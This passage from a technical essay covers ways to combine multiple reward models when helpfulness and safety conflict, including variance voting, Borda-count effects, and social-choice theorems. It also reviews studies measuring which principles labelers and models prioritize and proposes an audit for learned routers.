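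**Maximizing expected choiceworthiness** multiplies each theory's scores by the agent's credence in that theory and adds the results. At equal credences, the agent should divert the trolley when X is above 2. Multiplying deontology's scores by ten leaves its preferences unchanged but raises the threshold to 11, so the agent would never divert the trolley. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed that this rescaling changes what the agent does.

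**Nash voting** gives each theory the same voting budget. A separate neural network for each theory votes for or against every act, and each vote uses some of the budget. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and performs the act with the highest total. The networks are trained against each other, each to produce the best outcome by its own theory's standard. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can do better by changing its strategy alone.

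In the simple trolley problem, both networks learned to cast all their votes for the act their theory ranked highest, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of X, the number of people on the track. When each episode had two trolley problems, the networks saved some votes for the second, and the first decision became partly sensitive to X.

Nash voting also had trouble with compromises. In another grid world, the agent had three options:

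| | Push a large man in front of the trolley | Divert it toward two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting is nearly the best option under utilitarianism when X is large, and it avoids the worst option under deontology. Nash voting almost never chose it, because the theory with the higher credence could win the vote for its top-ranked option.

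**Variance voting** doesn't let the networks choose their votes. It computes them from the scores:

total for an act = Σ credence × (score − theory's average score) / theory's spread

The average is over the acts available in the current situation. The spread is the square root of the variance across those acts, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. Rescaling a theory multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the total stays the same. Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were similar, and it was sensitive to X even with a single decision.

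These experiments illustrate how the rules behave but are weak evidence about language models. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the theories' scores by hand and trained each version once. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they showed the result that seemed most representative to them.

### Equal gaps between two responses

If A and B are the only responses, variance voting keeps only their order on each criterion. The average helpfulness score is 0.7, and both responses are 0.2 away from it, so the spread is 0.2 and the normalized scores are +1 and −1. The safety scores are each 0.3 from their average, so they normalize to −1 and +1.

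| | Helpfulness | Safety | Total with weight w on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | 2w − 1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | 1 − 2w |

A wins whenever w is above 0.5, rather than above 0.6 as with the raw scores. Halving the safety scores no longer changes the winner, but neither does the size of the gap between the two responses on either criterion. At w = 0.51, A would win even if it were only slightly more helpful than B and far more dangerous. With two responses, this kind of normalization gives the same winner as a router that always picks the criterion with more weight.

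Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the spread over many situations, so a theory has more influence when its gap is larger than usual. If the trolley problem were a single choice with every X equally likely, the agent would divert the trolley at equal credences when X was above about 6.2, whichever scale deontology used. A developer could likewise divide each reward model's scores by its typical spread across the training prompts. But the choice of prompts would then implicitly weight the reward models against each other. Adding prompts with very large safety gaps would increase the typical safety spread and make safety count for less on the medicine question.

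Some current training methods instead normalize within each prompt. *GDPO* (2026) describes normalizing each reward separately across the responses to a prompt before adding the rewards together. This keeps a reward with a large scale from dominating and preserves more of the distinctions between combinations of rewards.

However, it can magnify noise. If all the responses to a recipe request are equally safe, small random differences in their safety scores get as much influence as the difference between a safe response and a life-threatening one would on another prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that no longer dividing by the spread improved results when rewards were noisy, but made little difference in mathematics, where rewards depended only on whether the answer was right.

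### How a dangerous response can help a less safe one

Another weakness of variance voting is that adding a response that can't win can change which response does. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.45, so B beats A. Now add D, the response that urges the user to take more, with scores of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. D can't win because it is worse than A on both criteria, but it increases the spread of the safety scores and reduces the spread of the helpfulness scores. A then beats B at any helpfulness weight above 0.42, so A wins.

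In reinforcement learning, the policy produces the responses used for normalization. A policy that sometimes gives dangerous answers could therefore weaken the safety signal that distinguishes its other answers from each other, although the signal against the dangerous answers would remain.

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same problem when they added an act that would harm a great many people. Neither theory ever favored this act, but adding it often changed the decision from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The added act increased utilitarianism's spread the most, so utilitarianism had less influence on the choice between the other two acts. It did not affect Nash voting.

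| Rule | Rescaling one theory | Sensitive to stakes | Chooses compromises | Ignores options that can't win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Changes the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash voting | No effect | Only across several decisions | Rarely | In this test |
| Variance voting | No effect | Yes | Yes | No |

Arrow's impossibility theorem explains why some failure of this kind is hard to avoid. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn every possible set of rankings from a finite group of voters into one consistent ranking. The rule must satisfy two conditions:

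- **Pareto:** if every voter ranks x above y, so does the rule.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the rule ranks x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) explains that any rule that meets both conditions is a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's preferences always prevail.

Variance voting meets the first condition and fails the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting does the reverse. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a good way of combining reward models, because a weighted sum on an agreed scale uses more information than rankings. But somebody has to decide how much helpfulness one point of safety is worth, and using normalization to set that value has side effects.

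### Hard routing and My Favorite Theory

The simplest way to avoid comparing theories is to follow only the one with the highest credence, a rule philosophers call My Favorite Theory. RODOS's router similarly picks the most likely domain and ignores the others.

The main objection to My Favorite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives an example with two acts. The first is worth 5 under the slightly more credible theory and 1 under the other, while the second is worth 4 under both. Following My Favorite Theory means choosing the first act, which is one point better than the second under the more credible theory but three points worse under the other. If the credences are 55% and 45%, the expected values are 3.2 for the first act and 4 for the second.

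Defenders reply that the objection assumes a common unit. A three-point loss under one theory outweighs a one-point gain under the other only if the points are comparable, and moral theories don't provide a way to convert between them. A developer who uses a router because the reward models' scores aren't comparable can make the same reply.

Gustafsson, who had helped develop versions of My Favorite Theory, then presents an argument against it that doesn't rely on an exchange rate. If an agent's favorite theory changes between decisions, following the favorite each time can be worse than another plan according to every theory. The same can happen with a router in the medicine example. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the balanced answer C, which scores 0.8 on both criteria, is available for each. On the first prompt, the router picks the helpfulness model, and the policy learns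 to give A instead of C. On the second, it picks the safety model, and the policy learns to give B instead of C.

| | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt: A instead of C | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Second prompt: B instead of C | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The router does worse on both criteria than a policy that always gives C, so it is worse however helpfulness is weighed against safety. Adding the raw scores with equal weights would have selected C both times. Gustafsson shows that variance normalization has the same problem if the scores are normalized over only the options available in each decision.

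This is a strong argument against changing priorities from prompt to prompt without a good reason, but not against routers that handle differences in the reward models' accuracy. If the safety model's scores were wrong on the first prompt, the apparent loss of 0.5 might not be real.

### The vote inside a single reward model

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons also uses a voting rule, usually without choosing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study labels that depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeler was or which criterion they used. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's chance of winning a comparison, averaged over the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly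 chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score.

Suppose 45% of labels on the medicine question follow helpfulness, 55% follow safety, and the responses are A, B and D.

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| B | 55% | – | 55% | 55% |
| D | 0% | 45% | – | 22.5% |

The reward model ranks A first, although B beats A in most labels. Without D, B would win. D helps A because A beats D on both criteria, while B beats D only on safety. The result therefore depends on the pool of responses, and also on the same label shares that determine ArmoRM's gate weights. Labelers can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count.

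Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind for every response. This condition reasonably describes labelers who make occasional mistakes, but not a value conflict. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. The reward model therefore learns to score that information lower, although a minority of users badly needs it.

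They also tested the effect of hidden criteria on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which are meant to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The first column of figures shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response to a safe one. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
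|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The last row uses a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because the labels conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a score near the bottom of the range (the first percentile). This roughly halved the preference for harmful responses compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. A developer could also use wide ranges to find value conflicts without knowing which criterion each labeler followed. But the choice of percentile still sets a tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the experiment tested only reward models, not policies trained with them.

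### When every criterion agrees but the reward doesn't

The Borda count at least respects unanimity, since a response that every labeler ranks above another also has a higher average. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this guarantee can fail if the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as it is in many reward models with a single layer on top of a frozen language model. With Bradley-Terry and a wide range of similar losses, every labeler can prefer one response to another and the best-fitting reward can still rank it lower. This doesn't contradict the Borda result, because a linear reward can't always produce the Borda ranking.

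In their counterexample, the voters disagree about most pairs, and the best compromise depends almost entirely on one feature. The voters all prefer the same response in one pair of nearly identical responses, but that response is slightly lower on the feature. Getting this pair wrong adds almost nothing to the loss, so training doesn't correct the error.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles such as helpfulness as the voters. They show that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can fail in the same way. They also prove that linear rewards respect unanimity under idealized conditions, where the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair. Choosing training pairs carefully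 may therefore help.

These theorems show that failures are possible but don't show that they are common. The known examples involve nearly identical responses, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) suggests that very small differences in reward may matter less than larger ones. A good reason to keep the reward models separate is that adding their scores with positive weights avoids the problem. A response that scores higher on every criterion then also has a higher total.

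### Combining objectives and groups

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, study a family of rules that includes the weighted sum. With weights α that add up to one, the combined reward is

r = (α₁r₁^p + α₂r₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p at most 1

When p is 1, this is a weighted sum. Lower values of p emphasize the lowest score more, and a p of minus infinity gives the worst-score rule. The table uses equal weights and the weaker version of C, which scores 0.6 on both criteria and never wins under a weighted sum.

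| p | A | B | Weaker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| −5 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| −∞ | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With a low enough p, the weaker C wins. The developer has to choose p as well as the weights, and p determines how much a very bad score on one criterion counts.

These rules don't solve the scale problem. As p approaches 0, the rule becomes a weighted product, and halving every safety score no longer changes the winner. But the product needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. At equal weights, B beats A because 0.5 × 0.9 is more than 0.9 × 0.3. Adding 0.5 to every safety score would make A win by 0.72 to 0.70, even though the Bradley-Terry probabilities would stay the same. In their theory, Xiong and Singh set the zero by assuming that the average reward of some baseline policy is known.

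Their method reaches a nonlinear goal through a series of weighted sums. The developer sets a target for the combined reward. In each round, the algorithm measures the policy's average rewards, finds the nearest point that meets the target, and sets the weights according to how far each objective has to move. It then mixes existing specialists by multiplying their probabilities, as Shi and colleagues did, so it needs no further training.

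With Llama 2 7B and p = 0.5, the method came closer than rewarded soups to the target for harmlessness and helpfulness at all five sets of weights. At equal weights, it missed the target by 0.015, while the soup missed by 0.078. On the worst-score rule, it beat a policy trained for that rule when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness. It lost when they were harmlessness and humor, where its lowest score was 1.10 and the other policy's was 1.15. Like the cost limit in *Safe RLHF*, the target applies only to averages.

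Xiong and Singh also let groups of people have different weights, values of p and targets while sharing the same reward models. Their consensus method searches for a policy as close as possible to meeting every group's target at once. A second method minimizes a combined measure of each group's shortfall, with a weight for each group. With two groups, the consensus method came closer than a worst-score alternative in seven of ten comparisons.

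The developer doesn't have to set the weight for each objective. Xiong and Singh propose asking people which objective differed most between two responses and estimating the weights from their answers, although their experiments use preset weights. This would give the developer some evidence about how people compare criteria, which separate rankings for helpfulness and safety can't provide. The developer would still have to decide how much each group counts and how demanding its target may be. With targets, a group could gain influence by asking for more than it needs, because the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose targets are further from being met.

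## Measuring which principle wins: the alignment discretion study

Weights, votes and targets all require someone to state priorities in advance. Researchers can also infer priorities from the choices people or models make when principles conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) does this for human labelers, reward models and language models. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a router, although the same measures would work for one.

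The study borrows the idea of discretion from law. Legislators can't settle every case in advance, so judges have some latitude when legal principles conflict or don't clearly apply. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that principles, unlike rules, have weight, so a principle can lose in one case and still count in the next. Labelers have the same kind of latitude. Suppose a user asks why they feel tired, and the labeler is told to favor responses that are accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. The labeler has to decide which of these principles matters most, usually without recording why.

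As soon as a developer releases a policy, it can repeat a labeler's choice across millions of conversations, whereas courts build up precedents case by case, which leaves time to review and correct them.

### From choices to priorities

For each pair of responses, Buyl and colleagues ask which response follows each principle better, and "neither" is a possible answer. A pair then falls into one of three cases:

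- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors one of the responses, and no principle favors the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favors each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either response.

With helpfulness and safety as the only principles, the answers to the medicine question give examples of all three:

| Pair | More helpful | Safer | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full answer) and B (cautious) | A | B | Conflict |
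| A and D (urges the user on) | A | A | Consensus |
| B and D | D | B | Conflict |
| A and a reworded copy of A | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

Four measures then describe how an annotator (a person or a model) chooses between responses. They exclude pairs on which the annotator has no preference.

- **Discretion arbitrariness** is the share of consensus pairs on which the annotator goes against the consensus. Someone who does so on 10 of 50 such pairs has an arbitrariness of 20%.
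- **Principle supremacy** is how often one principle beats another when the two conflict. If an annotator picks the safer response in 73 of 100 conflicts between safety and helpfulness, the supremacy of safety over helpfulness is 73%.
- **Principle priority** is a score w for each principle, fitted so that σ(w₁ − w₂) comes as close as possible to the supremacy of the first principle over the second. This is the Bradley-Terry model with principles in place of responses. A supremacy of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1. If helpfulness also beats brevity 73% of the time, safety leads brevity by 2, and the formula predicts that it wins 88% of their conflicts.
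- **Discretion discrepancy** is the share of all pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite order. If one annotator ranks safety first, helpfulness second and brevity third, and another swaps the first two, they disagree about one pair in three, or 33%. Unrelated rankings would average about 50%.

### Two datasets and twenty-one principles

Buyl and colleagues used 2,354 test pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind its labels, so they took 21 from an earlier project that asked members of the public what rules an AI should follow. These include being helpful, avoiding harm, protecting free speech and not giving official professional advice. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair followed each principle better. They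 presented every pair in both orders and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the model's answer.

The principles conflicted on only 15–20% of pairs. In one conflict, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One response offers to help fix the résumé, and the other asks whether it is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. GPT-4o judged the offer more helpful and the question better for the common good. The human labeler and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the question, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer.

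No principle won every conflict in Anthropic's data. Labelers sided most with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least with those for being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech.

The table shows each annotator's arbitrariness and discrepancy from the human labels, both in percent. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the human labels are those for overall preference.

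| | Arbitrariness, Anthropic | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, Anthropic | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | 28.9 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama reward model, trained on the dataset | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral reward model, trained on the dataset | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 21.0 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama policy, before and after RLHF | 66.1 → 67.3 | 48.2 → 50.3 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 51.3 → 51.9 |
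| Mistral policy, before and after RLHF | 8.0 → 9.1 | 58.7 → 60.1 | 39.1 → 43.9 | 42.3 → 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

### What the percentages mean

GPT-4o's arbitrariness score of below 1% is partly circular. Because GPT-4o also judged the principles, the score mostly shows that it is consistent with its own judgments. Other labelers' scores are affected too, since a labeler who disagrees with GPT-4o's reading of a principle can look arbitrary.

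"Arbitrary" is a strong word for the human results. The labelers had never seen this list of principles, although *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that many of them misread or ignored the principles. Those who labeled Anthropic's harmlessness data were asked only to mark the more harmful response. If two responses were equally harmless and one was more helpful, GPT-4o could find a consensus for the more helpful one while the labeler had no reason to choose it. Some of the 28.9% is probably also random error. Both reward models trained on Anthropic's labels went against the consensus less often than the labelers did, as one would expect if training averaged out some of the labelers' mistakes.

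The wording of the task may also explain some of the discrepancies. The language models had to say which response was better, not which was less harmful. That may be why DeepSeek-V3's priorities differ from people's by 52.8% on Anthropic's data but by only 16.1% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels are for overall preference. The priorities behind PKU-SafeRLHF's separate human labels for helpfulness and safety differ from those behind its overall labels by 25.6% and 32.1%. By this measure, changing the question people are asked matters about as much as replacing them with GPT-4o or Claude.

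The most worrying result for anyone training a policy is that the reward models' priorities didn't carry over to the policies. The Llama and Mistral reward models came fairly close to the human rankings, but the policies trained against them were no closer to those rankings than before training. Buyl and colleagues conclude that transferring human discretion to language models is an open problem.

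Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They asked each policy to pick between two responses, whereas RLHF trains a policy to write responses. A small model can learn to write safer answers without getting better at comparing them. The Llama policy went against the consensus about half the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, which is no better than chance, so it may have been bad at comparing responses. A better test would examine what the policies write when principles conflict.

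### Later tests with deliberate conflicts

Ordinary preference data contains few conflicts, so later studies generated them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set two of these values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs.

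Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests. For example, answers from Claude models more often favored ethical responsibility, while those from OpenAI's models more often favored efficiency.

The study also tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. On 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, all five models either broke the spec or gave responses that were unclear in their compliance. The figure was 5.1% for requests on which the models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases exposed contradictions in the spec. For example, when a request could be either dangerous or legitimate research, answering risked breaking the safety rules, while refusing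 broke the rule to assume good intentions.

In another case, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defense, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. All the answers complied with the spec, so it provided no basis for preferring the more useful refusals. The three models judging compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, mostly because they interpreted the principles differently, so written priorities still leave discretion to whoever applies them.

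Priorities also shift with context. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about human values and then 1,440 questions in which two values conflicted. Concern for people close to oneself and respect for tradition had higher priority in the conflict questions than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while conformity had lower priority for nine. Some of the shift may come from the change of format, because rating short descriptions of people is a different task from working through a dilemma.

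In the same study, models also had to argue for one side, for example as a security official or a civil rights activist in a dispute over surveillance. In 93 of 100 model-value pairs, the model expressed the value most when arguing for it, less with no role, and least when arguing against it. A test with one neutral wording can therefore miss how a model will respond to a user with a strong point of view.

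A single ranking summarizes some models better than others. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of values to each model's answers in the stress test and used it to predict which value would win in held-out questions. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. For a model like o4-mini, knowing that safety ranks above helpfulness is therefore little help in predicting which will win on the next prompt.

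### A proposed audit for a router

The audit described here is a proposal. It applies these measures to a router that picks one reward model from a pool:

1. The developer writes down which criterion should win on each kind of prompt, before looking at the router's choices.
2. The developer samples prompts from the training data, has the policy write two responses to each, and runs every reward model in the pool on both.
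3. People examine the pairs on which the reward models disagree, keep the value conflicts and set aside the accuracy gaps for an ordinary accuracy test.
4. The developer runs the router on the value conflicts, logs which reward model it picks, and calculates how often each criterion wins on each kind of prompt.
5. The developer compares those rates with the written priorities and investigates any mismatch.

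If 15–20% of pairs conflict and half of those turn out to be accuracy gaps, finding 300 value conflicts takes about 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. The developer doesn't need to train a policy to run this test, so it would cost little compared with a training run. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of prompt | Value conflicts | Safety wins | Written priority |
|---|---|---|---|
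| Doses of medicines | 100 | 30% | Safety |
| Weapons | 100 | 97% | Safety |
| Dark humor | 100 | 68% | Helpfulness |
| All | 300 | 65% | – |

The overall figure of 65% suggests a moderate preference for safety, but the router gets two of the three priorities backwards. It has probably learned to recognize prompts that sound alarming, and a polite question about a dose doesn't sound alarming. With 100 conflicts of each kind, the margin of error is at most about ten points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

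Other designs need small changes to the test. A gate doesn't make a single choice that the developer could log, and its weights don't show which criterion prevailed, even if they are as readable as ArmoRM's. The developer would instead record which response gets the higher combined score. A bandit's choices change as the policy trains, so the developer would repeat the test at several points during training.

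*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) tests how 27 language models choose between principles in ten scenarios, each worded 21 ways. Every question appeared twice with the options in opposite order, and an answer counted only if the model picked the same principle both times. This consistency ranged from 50% for an early Llama 3 model to 97% for a Claude Opus model. A developer could use similar controls by rewording each prompt and checking whether the router still picks the same reward model. If the router also reads the responses, as BayesianRouter does, the developer should swap their order too.

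The audit also has to cover the reward models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reward models built on Llama ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about care and loyalty higher. Replacing one safety model with another could therefore change the policy's values without changing the router's log.

OpenAI has done something similar for finished models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 test prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. A model graded each response using the spec and a short description of what compliance meant for that prompt. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, which weight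 every prompt equally regardless of importance.

A router audit needs written priorities that are specific enough to test. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", in which each policy and instruction has a level of authority that helps decide which one applies. This works well when a user's instruction conflicts with a developer's. The medicine question involves only one user and one instruction, so the developer would still need a rule about how much detail and caution to include.

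### Whether learned routers hide tradeoffs

A router makes a discretionary decision each time its reward models conflict over values, and these decisions are largely unreviewed in the systems examined so far. Developers report benchmark accuracy, which doesn't show which values the router prioritizes, and LASeR's developers acknowledge that it ignores safety tradeoffs. A router also outputs only a probability or a weight, so a reviewer who disagrees with a choice has no reasoning to examine.

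It is less clear how often this happens. Buyl and colleagues found no conflict on 80–85% of pairs, even though both of their datasets are about safety. If that is typical, a router's choice usually involves no tradeoff, and the router only needs to pick the more accurate reward model.

But the share of conflicts depends heavily on how one counts them. Lee and colleagues' reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness disagreed on 74% of pairs. GPT-4o could rate neither response as better, whereas a reward model almost always scores one slightly higher. The responses also came from different models. A router's developer should therefore measure the rate on the router's own pool and prompts, ignoring very small gaps between scores. Even at 15%, a run with 100,000 pairs would include 15,000 unreviewed decisions, and the rare conflicts may include the most dangerous prompts.

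The main alternative to routing, a single reward model trained on everyone's labels, isn't obviously more transparent. It also settles conflicts between helpfulness and safety, through the implicit vote that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified. The discretion measures require only the model's choices, so an outsider can still use them to find out how often the model favors helpfulness over safety when they conflict.

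If a single reward model prefers the dangerous answer D to the cautious answer B, the outsider can't easily find out why. The model may have failed to detect the danger, or it may have detected it and given more weight to helpfulness. With a router, the developer can run the safety model on the same pair. If the safety model prefers D, it is wrong and needs better training data. If it prefers B but the router picked the helpfulness model, the router set the priority, and the developer can override it with a rule for questions about doses.

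The claim that learned routers settle tradeoffs without examination is therefore mostly right about how developers have used them so far, but routing does not make examination harder than it would be with a single reward model. Keeping the reward models separate makes it easier to find the cause of a bad choice, provided the developer logs the router's choices, runs the other reward models on a sample of them, and has someone read the results.
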